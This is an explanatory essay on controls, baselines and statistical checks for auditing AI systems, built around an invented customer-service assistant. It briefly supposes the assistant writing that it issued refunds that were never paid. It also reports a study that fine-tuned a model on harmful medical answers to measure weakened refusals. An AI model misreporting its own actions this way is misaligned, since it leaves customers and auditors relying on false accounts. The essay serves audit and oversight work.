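# Control groups, reference populations and unmodified baselines in AI audits

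## What a control group adds to an audit

In an AI audit, auditors compare how a system behaves with how it ought to behave. They take most of their methods of comparison from medicine, agriculture and factory inspection. Researchers in those fields developed the methods in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because a single result is very hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

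Suppose a company reports that its AI assistant resolved 9,000 of the 10,000 customer requests it received last month. That 90% rate could be excellent or poor, and it could have little to do with the assistant, since many customers may have had questions that any help page would have answered.

If the company had kept the previous version running on some of that month's requests, it would know what the latest update did. If the old version had closed 89% of its requests, the update would have added about one percentage point.

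An audit could also compare the assistant with staff who answer requests without it. If the staff close 93%, the company may have saved money, but it has not improved its service. Both groups need comparable requests, because companies often pass the hard ones to people, which makes the staff look worse than they are. Statisticians call this selection bias, an error that arises when the cases included in a comparison differ from those left out.

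"Resolved" may also mean only that the customer stopped writing. Suppose an outsider reads 200 of the 9,000 closed requests, picked at random, and finds that 140 of those customers got what they needed. The figure drops to about 63% (70% of 90%), plus any requests the assistant solved but left open. The outsider has to judge the old version's and the staff's requests in the same way, or the company will be comparing 63% on a strict measure with 93% on a lax one.

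### The control group

A control group is a set of cases that investigators treat the same as the others except for the one thing under study, so they can attribute a difference in results to that thing.

Cowan, Diehl and Baker (1942), in *Vitamins for the Prevention of Colds*, gave vitamin C to 233 students at the University of Minnesota who volunteered because they caught a lot of colds. They reported 5.5 colds a year before the study and had 1.9 during it, a fall of 65.5%. Another 194 students, who didn't know they were the controls, took placebo tablets of the same size, shape and taste. Their colds fell from 5.9 to 2.2, or 62.7%.

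So vitamin C accounted for almost none of the improvement. Cowan admitted being unable to explain it, but guessed that students who take a pill every day are more likely to remember a hat and coat in a Minnesota winter. More mundane explanations are possible. People tend to volunteer for a study of colds after an unusually bad spell, and a more ordinary year usually follows. The earlier counts also came from the students' memories, while the later ones came from reports made during the year.

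The remaining difference was a third of a cold per person, which chance would produce three or four times in a hundred. Cowan and colleagues called this probably significant but doubted that it mattered in practice. Almost thirty years later, Diehl (1971), in *Vitamin C for Colds*, wrote that the two groups had reported "essentially the same results", which is stronger than the original wording but probably fair. The vitamin group had started with 0.4 fewer colds a year, so the controls improved slightly more, by 3.7 colds compared with 3.6 for the vitamin group.

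Diehl insisted in 1942 that a control group which receives nothing is worthless, because taking a tablet changes people's behaviour whatever the tablet contains. The invented company could easily make the equivalent mistake. If it gives a redesigned help page only to customers of the new assistant, it will measure the combined effect of the assistant and the page.

### Random assignment

Cowan and colleagues put students into the two groups alternately. With alternation, anyone who knows the sequence knows which group the next person will join and can interfere with the assignment.

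Doctors did exactly that in a British trial of a serum for pneumonia. The James Lind Library's *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* recounts that they deliberately placed older patients in the control group so as not to waste serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so a useless serum could have looked effective. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the trial in 1933 in a report so damning that the Medical Research Council's secretary kept it even from the doctors concerned. Hill later designed the allocation for the council's 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, in which chance decided each patient's group and the doctors could not see the sequence in advance. (Oddly, Hill's own textbook went on defending alternation until its 1955 edition.)

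Ronald Fisher had come to random assignment earlier and by another route, at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) wanted to make field trials more precise and to get a valid estimate of their remaining error. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, goes through Fisher's example of why that estimate is needed. An acre with manure yields 10% more than a similar acre without it, but the manure may not be the cause if gaps of that size also occur between acres treated the same way.

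Counting past cases would show how often chance alone produces a 10% gap, but Fisher reckoned that this would take about 500 years of harvests from equally treated plots. With statistical theory, ten years would be enough. If those ten years give a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of 3%, chance produces a gap above roughly 6.7% only about one year in twenty, so a 10% gap is worth taking seriously. Fisher then proposed a design that needs no past records. The experimenter divides the land into many plots and randomly chooses which ones get manure. The variation among plots with the same treatment shows how large a difference chance can make.

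Fisher's tea-tasting test shows why the shuffle is enough. In the wording that Brown University's *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher* reproduces, a woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups, four of each kind, in an order set by cards or dice, and has to sort them into two fours. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight:

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

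Someone who is guessing therefore gets everything right one time in 70, or 1.4%. If the host insists on a perfect score, that is the test's false alarm rate, meaning how often someone without the ability passes. If the host also accepts three right out of each four, another 16 sortings pass and the rate rises to 17 in 70, about 24%. These rates don't depend on any facts about tea, but they do depend on using dice to arrange the cups, because a host who arranged them by hand might fall into a pattern that the woman could guess.

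Random assignment has a limit, which Speed raises in criticising Fisher's own use of it. Results often vary far more from year to year than between plots in one season, so even a well-randomised trial in a single year may be a poor guide to other years. Likewise, a company that tries out an assistant only in a quiet January may learn little about how it performs in busier months.

### Blinding

Blinding means that the participants in a study, the people who run it, or both don't know which group a case belongs to. In an early example from Nuremberg in 1835, a group of sceptical physicians tested whether people could detect any effect from a homeopathic solution. They numbered the vials of homeopathic and neutral solution and shuffled them thoroughly, and neither they nor the participants knew who had received which. According to the James Lind Library, this is also the oldest known report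 of random allocation in a clinical trial. The design was still flawed, because a dishonest participant could invent symptoms.

In the company's case, the outsider should see each request and its answer without being told whether the assistant or a member of staff wrote the answer. Writing style can still reveal the author.

### Negative and positive controls

A control group supplies the comparison that a study is about. Laboratory workers also use the word "control" for a side test of whether the method works at all. A negative control is a comparison in which no effect should appear, and if one does, the method is at fault. A positive control is a case with a known or planted effect, which the method must detect before anyone relies on its negative results elsewhere. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, found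 that researchers use these terms loosely. "Negative control", for example, can mean a group that gets no treatment, a group that gets the usual treatment, or a separate population that should not respond.

An allergist's skin prick test includes a negative and a positive control. The doctor pricks the skin through drops of suspected allergens and looks for swelling about 15 minutes later. *Diagnostic tools in Rhinology* requires two more pricks in every test, one with salt water or the liquid used to dilute the allergens, and one with histamine, which causes the swelling in a real allergic reaction.

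- Some people's skin swells at any prick. The salt water exposes this, and the *Turkish Guideline for Diagnosis and Treatment of Allergic Rhinitis (ART)* treats the whole test as invalid if that swelling is larger than 3 mm.
- Other patients have taken antihistamines, which suppress the reaction. Their skin barely responds to histamine either, so a flat result for cat or pollen proves nothing.

A negative control can also check whether two groups were alike to begin with. Hunter and colleagues describe a study in which researchers encouraged some people to vote in 1998 and followed their turnout in 1999. The researchers also compared the groups' turnout in 1996, which the encouragement could not have changed. They found no substantial difference, so chance differences between the groups were unlikely to explain the 1999 results. However, a clean negative control doesn't rule out bias, because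 two biases can cancel out, according to the article *Negative controls*.

The invented company could run both checks on its outside judge. For the positive control, it includes some requests that it knows went unresolved and checks whether the judge marks them as unresolved. For the negative control, it randomly splits one version's requests into two groups and labels them as if they came from two versions. If the judge finds a clear difference between the groups, something is wrong with the judging.

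### Control charts

Next month the assistant closes 89%. Has it got worse?

The engineer Walter Shewhart worked on this problem for Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company had learned around 1920 that adjusting a machine after every deviation from the average could make its output more variable. If a rod comes out slightly long by chance and the worker resets the machine to compensate, later rods will tend to be short. But some deviations come from a real fault, and ignoring those is expensive.

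Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asks the reader to write the letter "a" repeatedly. No two come out the same, however hard the writer tries, but they vary within a range, and one person's can be told apart from another's. Shewhart defines a process as under control when past experience allows us to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. A process can be under control and still perform badly, as with an assistant that fails a steady 40% of customers.

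The tool Shewhart devised in 1924 is the control chart. It plots results in order of time around a central line for the average, with a limit on either side at three standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual measure of spread). Points inside the limits count as ordinary variation, and a point outside is a reason to look for a cause. For the assistant, with an average of 90% and about 2,500 requests a week, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is

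$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2500}} = 0.006$$

or 0.6 of a percentage point, which puts the limits at 88.2% and 91.8%. A week at 89% calls for no action and a week at 87% calls for an investigation. The formula assumes that requests succeed or fail independently of one another. A single outage can sink hundreds at once, so it is safer to take the spread from the weekly figures themselves.

NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the chance of a false alarm at 0.27% per point if the variation is normally distributed. At that rate, a company that plots one point a day should expect a false alarm about once a year, and a company with fifty such charts should expect nearly one a week. Tighter limits catch real changes sooner but raise more false alarms. Shewhart settled on three standard deviations because in practice they roughly balanced slow detection against false alarms. A slow drift can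 stay inside the limits for a long time, so he also recommended watching for runs of seven or more points on the same side of the central line.

Hospitals now use the same charts, partly to keep managers from reacting to the latest bad figure when it lies within the usual range, as *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* explains. A chart cannot identify the cause of a change. If the assistant's figure drops to 87% in the week of an update, the update may be the cause, or a billing error may have brought in many angry customers. To tell which, auditors need a group of customers who still have the old version.

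### What auditors compare in an AI system

Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, describe an AI audit as a comparison of a system's actual outputs with its "nominal" outputs, the ones it should produce. An auditor therefore has to decide what to feed the system and what to expect back, and both depend on the object of the audit:

- A model is the trained program itself, and an auditor can put questions to it directly.
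- A deployed product is a model together with its instructions, filters, search tools and users, any of which may change while the model stays the same.
- A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test questions. The auditor wants to know whether it reflects the ability that the test's name promises.
- An effect on people is a difference in what happens to them, such as whether customers get their refunds or patients the right diagnosis. Reading the model's answers will not settle that.

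Developers usually build a language model in stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it can, for example, follow instructions or handle insurance claims. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is called the base model. One company's finished model can be the base model for another company's fine-tuning.

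An unmodified baseline is a frozen copy or earlier state of the system that lacks the change under audit. In an audit of fine-tuning, the base model can serve as the baseline. If the maker keeps updating a product, the auditor needs a copy saved before the updates began and has to ask for it in time.

A reference group, or reference population, is a set of models, people or test items outside the audited system whose behaviour shows what is ordinary. For the assistant, ten similar companies could serve as a reference group. Their resolution rates would show whether 90% is unusual, but not what caused it, because those companies have different customers and products.

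A reference group can be useful without being right, which matters because many systems have no available correct answer for an auditor to check against. Harvey and colleagues take the example of motion capture, in which sensors record the surface of a moving body and software infers the skeleton inside. The true length of a forearm is hard to establish because nobody can see a living person's bones to measure them, and the distance between points on the skin changes with posture. The auditors compared the software's lengths with tape measurements, which are subject to the same problem. Their solution is symmetry, a principle from the sociology of science under which auditors treat each measurement as provisionally true, work out what would follow, and investigate where the two conflict. Suppose the software gives 25 cm and the tape 27 cm. The audit has then found a disagreement, but not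 yet where the error lies. Even if the two methods agreed, both could be wrong in the same direction.

An external audit is done by a party that neither built nor operates the system. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says companies' self-assessments are valuable because insiders have access to the relevant material and because internal practices were more mature than external ones at the time. But it says self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be.

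## Why a system's own evidence is not enough

An organisation can check itself strictly and still learn nothing from the checks. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads but doesn't know whether it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes how she tries to find out.

Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "F" and so believes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with that belief and infers that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this many times, finds that the gauge was right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

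In the story the gauge is reliable, so everything Roxanne believes along the way is true. But the gauge is her only evidence of how much is in the tank. If it had been stuck on "F", it would have had the same perfect record.

William Alston used the term epistemic circularity for defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because "the gauge is reliable" is not one of Roxanne's premises, though it must be true for her to be entitled to them. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

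Alston allowed that if a source is in fact reliable, and we don't demand proof of that in advance, then beliefs based on it are justified, and so perhaps is the conclusion, drawn from those beliefs, that it is reliable. But a crystal-ball gazer can make the same argument, because if the ball is reliable, its record, as judged by the ball, will show it. An auditor has to separate the sources that deserve trust from those that don't, and this argument can't do that.

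AI companies can end up in Roxanne's position without noticing. Suppose the invented company's records show a refund whenever the assistant writes that it has issued one. An auditor who compares the assistant's messages with the records will find that they match perfectly, even if no customer got any money.

### What a passed check is worth

An inquiry that could not have gone against a conclusion cannot support it either. The idea is an old one, and probability theory gives it an exact form. Before a check, the probability that a system is sound is an average of the two probabilities that could follow it:

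$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{sound}\mid\text{fail})$$

If a pass would raise the probability, a fail would have to lower it. If a fail is impossible, a pass leaves the probability where it was. (Some systems also keep the bad news from ever arising, as when a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.)

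Most self-checks are better than Roxanne's, but often only slightly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 800 are sound and 200 are faulty, so the odds that a system is sound are 4:1. A self-check passes 99% of the sound systems and 90% of the faulty ones. An outside check also passes 99% of the sound systems, but only 20% of the faulty ones.

| Check | Sound systems that pass | Faulty systems that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a fail |
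|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's method | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 80% | (nothing ever fails) |
| Self-check | 792 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 81% | 29% |
| Outside check | 792 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 95% | 5% |

The same result comes from multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$4 \times \frac{0.99}{0.90} = 4.4 \qquad\qquad 4 \times \frac{0.99}{0.20} = 19.8$$

Odds of 4.4:1 are a probability of about 81%, and odds of 19.8:1 are about 95%. Both checks pass sound systems at the same rate, so the whole difference comes from how often they pass faulty ones. If a company advertises how reliably good systems pass its check, that number is less useful than the rate at which faulty systems pass.

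To learn how often faulty systems pass the check, someone has to run it on systems with known faults, which is the positive control. Repeating the self-check is no substitute. If each repeat gave a faulty system an independent 10% chance of failing and a sound one an independent 1% chance, ten passes in a row would raise the probability that the system is sound to 91%. But in practice, a faulty system that passes once will usually pass again for the same reason.

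The last column of the table shows that a failed self-check lowers the probability from 80% to 29%, even though a pass provides almost no information. Evidence from inside a system can therefore be good for finding faults but bad for ruling them out.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 of the assistant's answers and flags 100 as bad. This could mean that there are 100 bad answers and the checker caught them all, that there are 200 and it missed half, or that there are none and it raises a false alarm on one good answer in ten.

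Write $\theta$ for the true share of bad answers, $\beta$ for the miss rate (the share of bad answers that the checker overlooks) and $\alpha$ for the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{share flagged} = \theta(1-\beta) + (1-\theta)\alpha$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. Another million answers would measure the flagged share more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit.

If the auditor knows the checker's two error rates from another source, the equation can be solved for $\theta$. Without those rates, treating the flagged share as the failure rate can be badly wrong, as Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. They add that false alarms usually distort the estimate more than misses do, which makes sense when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are bad, a checker that misses none of them but raises false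 alarms on 5% of good answers will flag about 6% of all answers.

A second checker helps less than one would hope. Suppose two checkers read the same 1,000 answers, with these results:

| | Second checker flags | Second checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker flags** | 50 | 50 |
| **First checker passes** | 50 | 850 |

The table is consistent with either 200 bad answers or 100, and the data give no reason to prefer either number. If 200 answers are bad and each checker catches half of them with no false alarms, both could catch the same 50, each would catch another 50 alone, and the last 50 would go unflagged, as would the 800 good answers. If instead 100 answers are bad, and each checker catches 70% of them but also flags one in thirty of the 900 good answers, the two checkers could both flag the same 49 bad answers and one good one, and the other three cells would also match the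 table exactly.

There are now five unknowns: the share of bad answers and each checker's two error rates. The table has four cells, but they have to add up to 1,000, so it provides only three equations.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solve this problem without correct answers by applying both tests to a second population with a different failure rate. The second population adds three equations and one unknown, its own failure rate, for a total of six equations and six unknowns.

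Suppose the auditor takes another 1,000 answers, from a harder topic. This time both checkers flag 125, each flags another 125 alone, and 625 pass both. If each checker catches half of all bad answers and raises no false alarms, 500 bad answers would produce exactly these counts. If each catches 70% of bad answers and raises false alarms on one in thirty good ones, it would take 325 bad answers for each checker to flag 250, but then both would flag 160, not 125, so the auditor can rule out that explanation.

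Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, with data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the measured rates were 3.0% and 3.3%.

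The agreement is impressive, but those patients all had the disease, so their cases could not reveal false alarms. They also came from the same sanatorium study that had supplied most of the data.

The method also needs several assumptions:

- The failure rates of the two populations must differ, or the second one adds nothing new.
- Each checker must have the same error rates in both populations. Walter and Irwig give breast screening as a case where this may fail, because breast tissue changes with age. AI audits have the same problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the error rates of an AI judge can depend on the records it reads, so an auditor cannot in general carry them over from one AI agent to another.
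- The checkers must be better than chance. Every solution has a mirror image in which good and bad answers swap places and the checkers are mostly wrong, and it fits the data equally well.
- The checkers' errors must be independent. Among cases of the same true status, a mistake by one checker must not make a mistake by the other more likely.

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence between tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example used two skin tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of infections in sheep and goats, is stricter. It does not assume independence between two of its tests, because they measure the same biological process.

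### Adding a third checker

Three checkers can sort cases into eight patterns, which gives seven equations for seven unknowns (two error rates for each checker and one failure rate), so a single population is enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate such error rates when nobody knows a patient's true condition. The calculation starts with a guess about each case, calculates the error rates that follow, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

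Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had read each man's chest X-ray for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men with thickening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| Miss rate, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 4.5% |

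Treating the majority as correct makes every reader look better. If two of the three readers miss thickening in the same man, he counts as healthy, so their misses are not counted and the third reader's correct finding becomes a false alarm. The model allows for such cases, but its estimates are rough. About 90 of the men had thickening, so the standard errors of the miss rates range from 11 to 17 percentage points.

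Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the same figures could arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes and reader 2 did not. Three checkers can't settle this, because they give only seven equations for seven unknowns. Four checkers give 15 equations for nine unknowns, and an auditor can use the six extra equations to test whether independence fits the data. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may miss real dependence.

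Computer scientists later applied the same reasoning to AI classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) show how to estimate the error rates of three or more classifiers and the true share of each category. Their method requires that the classifiers' errors be independent and that more than half of the classifiers do better than chance.

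### When the checkers share a blind spot

Suppose the company has three AI checkers and 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are bad. Half of the bad answers quote an old refund policy. All three checkers learned that policy, so none of them flags those answers. Each checker independently catches 90% of the other 1,000 bad answers, and none flags a good answer.

There are 2,000 bad answers and each checker misses 55% of them, but the pattern of flags is now exactly what 1,000 bad answers and a miss rate of 10% would produce. An auditor who assumes the checkers' errors are independent will get those two wrong figures, with a perfect fit. Adding a fourth checker with the same training, or a second population, would only confirm the wrong result.

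This is a common-mode failure, in which several checkers fail at once from a shared cause. Walter and Irwig expected errors to be correlated in this way among clinicians with similar training, and noted that error rates then look lower than they are.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, think the errors of large language models are likely to depend on one another, because the models share training text and are often trained on one another's output. They prove that if the errors may depend on one another in any way, the data are consistent with every failure rate from 0% to 100%, however many models vote, because the votes might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that bad cases attract at least as many flags as good ones does not narrow this range.

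What does help is evidence about the checkers from outside. Suppose someone has established, on cases with known answers, that a checker catches at least half of all bad answers and passes at least 95% of good ones. If it flags 10% of the assistant's answers, Chen and colleagues' formula puts the failure rate between

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95} \approx 5.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.10}{0.50} = 20\%$$

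That range is wide, but it holds without any assumption about independence. It does assume that the checker is as accurate on the assistant's answers as it was on the known cases. In one example, where three language models labelled text as toxic or not, using separate accuracy figures for each model roughly halved the range compared with counting votes.

Asking one model the same question several times is an easy way to collect more answers, but it is a poor substitute for adding independent checkers. The simplest model of repeated ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) requires the ratings to be independent given the true answer. An assistant that has learned the wrong refund policy will probably repeat the same error every time, which would violate that requirement.

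### Models correcting their own mistakes

Models can also fail to use information they already have. Tsui (2025) measured this in *Self-Correction Bench* by giving models a question together with a wrong answer. In one condition, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. Everything else was the same.

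Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of corrections that disappear when the error moves into the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 60 of 100 errors when they come from a user but only 21 of the same 100 when they appear in its own reply, it corrects 65% fewer, so its blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips (one plus one is three) to mistakes in multi-step mathematics, and Tsui judged the corrections against known answers.

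Tsui planted these errors, though, and says that the size of the effect reflects the experiment's design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. When errors that the models had actually made and left uncorrected were presented to them as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest at all. I expect an auditor to care more about this smaller figure, since it suggests that showing a model its own work as someone else's recovers only a small part of what it missed.

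The cause seems to be training. Most of the conversations that developers use to fine-tune ordinary models contain no corrections, so the models rarely learn to stop and say "wait". Adding "wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples from a collection rich in corrections cut it by 76%. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or even negative blind spot.

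So 64.5% is a poor guide to newer reasoning models, and self-correction can clearly improve. But better habits only help with errors that a model is able to recognise. If it has never seen the new refund policy, it can reread its answer as often as it likes. (Models that act as judges may also favour their own text, which is a separate bias.)

### What disagreement reveals

Auditors can still learn some things from a system's own evidence. If the assistant closes a request as resolved and the same customer writes back an hour later with the same complaint, auditors can tell without an answer key that something is wrong.

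Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out the limits of this kind of evidence in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. Suppose two AI judges mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them has made 15 or more errors and is at most 85% accurate. If the company requires each judge to be at least 90% accurate, the disagreement can trigger an alarm even when nobody knows any of the correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that such alarms give no false positives, but they don't identify which judge is at fault.

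If the two judges agree on all 100 answers, no such conclusion follows. They may both be right every time or wrong every time.

Arithmetic alone can sometimes reveal shared errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for three classifiers with independent errors. The share of bad answers among 1,000 has to be a whole number divided by 1,000, but when the errors are correlated, the formula usually gives a number with a square root in it, which no count could produce. Majority voting gives no such warning, because its estimates always look plausible, even when they are far off (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023, *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*).

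The square-root test is too sensitive to be much use by itself, because almost any real sample contains some slight correlation. It would also miss the worst case, the three checkers with the old refund policy, because their flags match those of independent checkers exactly.

### Who checks the outside source?

If an assistant's word needs independent checking, the auditor's may need it too. The philosopher Guido Melchior illustrates this problem with thermometers in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*. A second thermometer can show whether the first is accurate, but then the pair needs checking, which takes a third. Anyone who insists on proving a source reliable before using it will either keep checking forever or return to a source they have already used.

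In real audits, people often provide the labels that auditors use to measure an AI judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that those labels must themselves be reliable, or somebody must measure their errors too. Otherwise the auditor has only measured how well the judge agrees with the people. On MT-Bench, a test in which judges choose the better of two AI answers, Corrada-Emmanuel reports 80% agreement across more than 5,000 human judgements. Two people who disagree on a fifth of the cases can't average more than 90% accuracy, whatever the right answers are.

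The objection is correct that no outside source is guaranteed to be reliable. But an audit only has to persuade people who doubt the system being audited, not people who doubt everything. An argument can do that if it doesn't depend on the system's own evidence.

An independent source can also contradict Roxanne's gauge, which the gauge's own reading cannot do. Suppose she buys a dipstick with eight marks, and her brother fills the tank to a random mark each morning. If the gauge's reading has nothing to do with the fuel level, it will match an accurate dipstick about one time in eight, so the chance of five matches in a row is about one in 32,768. If the dipstick had random errors of its own, the readings would mostly differ, and she would know that something needed fixing, but not whether it was the gauge or the dipstick.

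Roxanne can still be fooled if the dipstick and the gauge are wrong in the same way, perhaps because one garage supplied both and marked them for a smaller tank. She doesn't need to prove that the dipstick is perfect, but she needs some reason to think that its errors and the gauge's have different causes. She could start by asking where each of them came from.

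## Choosing the comparison and the sample size

"The assistant works well" is too vague to audit. Before collecting data, the auditor rewrites the claim as a difference between the assistant and a specific comparison, and states which users and cases it covers. For the invented company, the claim might become: "On refund requests from British customers in March, the updated assistant gives wrong information at most two percentage points more often than the February version."

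*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which presents advice from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that outside evaluators settle their purpose first, because every later choice depends on it. The most important of those choices is which reference to use for comparison.

| Claim | Suitable reference | What the comparison cannot show |
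|---|---|---|
| The provider serves the stated model | The same model, obtained from its maker | Whether the model is any good, or what the provider serves to customers who aren't testing it |
| Fine-tuning added nothing unwanted | The base model, given the same questions | Faults the base model already had, or faults the questions don't touch |
| The model is unusually evasive | Models from several other makers | Which answer is right, or whether all the makers avoid the same subject |
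| The score reflects ability | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | Whether the ability matters outside the test |
| The tool helps its users | Similar people, picked at random, who work without it | Whether it would help other people or with other tasks |
| The deployed system decides well | A random share of cases that the system may not decide | Why it decides badly, or whether the auditor is measuring the right outcome |

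*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests the evasiveness claim by giving the same prompts to peer models from different providers. It doesn't assume that any of the peers is unbiased, but like any reference, they must be independent of the audited system.

Two reasonable references can give quite different answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The original model had refused 87% of clearly harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refused 62%, a drop of 25 points. But a second copy, fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, refused 79%. Measured against that copy, the drop is 16 points.

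Kaplan used the harmlessly fine-tuned copy as the main reference, because any fine-tuning can weaken refusals and the study was about the harmful content. A hospital deciding whether to replace the original model would care about the 25 points. (With only 35 harmful requests in the test, the gap between the original and the harmless copy could be chance.)

### Saving the baseline

The February version of the assistant may not exist in April, because providers withdraw old models and update others without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

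The auditor needs an exact record of the baseline. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) asks for the precise model version, the date of access, every setting and the full wording of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour. The International Network also asks for the name of the company that ran the model, because the same model can have different capabilities when served by different providers.

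An auditor who has the model's files can identify them with a checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different string. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) records checksums for its plan and all its scripts, and its analysis stops if a script has changed. The paper acknowledges that only its authors' private records show when the plan was frozen, so an outsider can confirm that a copy of the plan is the same one but not that it came before the results. Sending the plan's checksum to an outside party on the day of the freeze would make the timing verifiable too.

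Outsiders can't compute a checksum for a model they reach only through the company's website or service. They can ask the company to keep the old version running. If it won't, they can put all the audit questions to the model now and store the answers, though this won't help with questions they think of later.

### How many cases

The auditor next chooses the outcome to measure and the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the February version gives wrong information in 2% of refund requests. With 10,000 requests a month, a rise to 4% would mean 200 more misled customers a month, and the company agrees that it would want to know about a rise that large.

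The number of cases depends on two risks. The auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If different requests go to each version, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket measures the chance variation the two failure rates produce, and the denominator is the square of the difference to detect.

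Because of that square, smaller differences take many more requests to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,820 requests per version. Raising the power to 90% for the original difference takes about 1,520 per version. A company that checks only 200 requests per version has roughly a one in five chance of noticing that its failure rate has doubled.

AI developers often skip this calculation. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that a two-point gap between models on a test of a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. In one public ranking it re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

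### Giving both versions the same cases

The auditor can usually manage with fewer requests by giving the same ones to both versions. Some requests are hard for any assistant. If one version happens to get more of them, it looks worse, but if both get the same ones, that source of error disappears. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this with the variance of the difference between systems A and B:

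$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The last term is the covariance, which is large when the two systems tend to fail on the same questions. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the saving depends on how many of the better version's failures the other version shares:

| Share of the better version's failures that the other also gets wrong | Requests needed |
|---|---|
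| None | 1,170 |
| 4%, as chance alone would produce | 1,140 |
| Half | 780 |
| All | 385 |

Separate groups need 1,140 requests each, so even the 1,140 in the second row is half their total. But with the 385 requests in the bottom row, the two versions would differ on only about eight, so a few grading mistakes could overturn the result.

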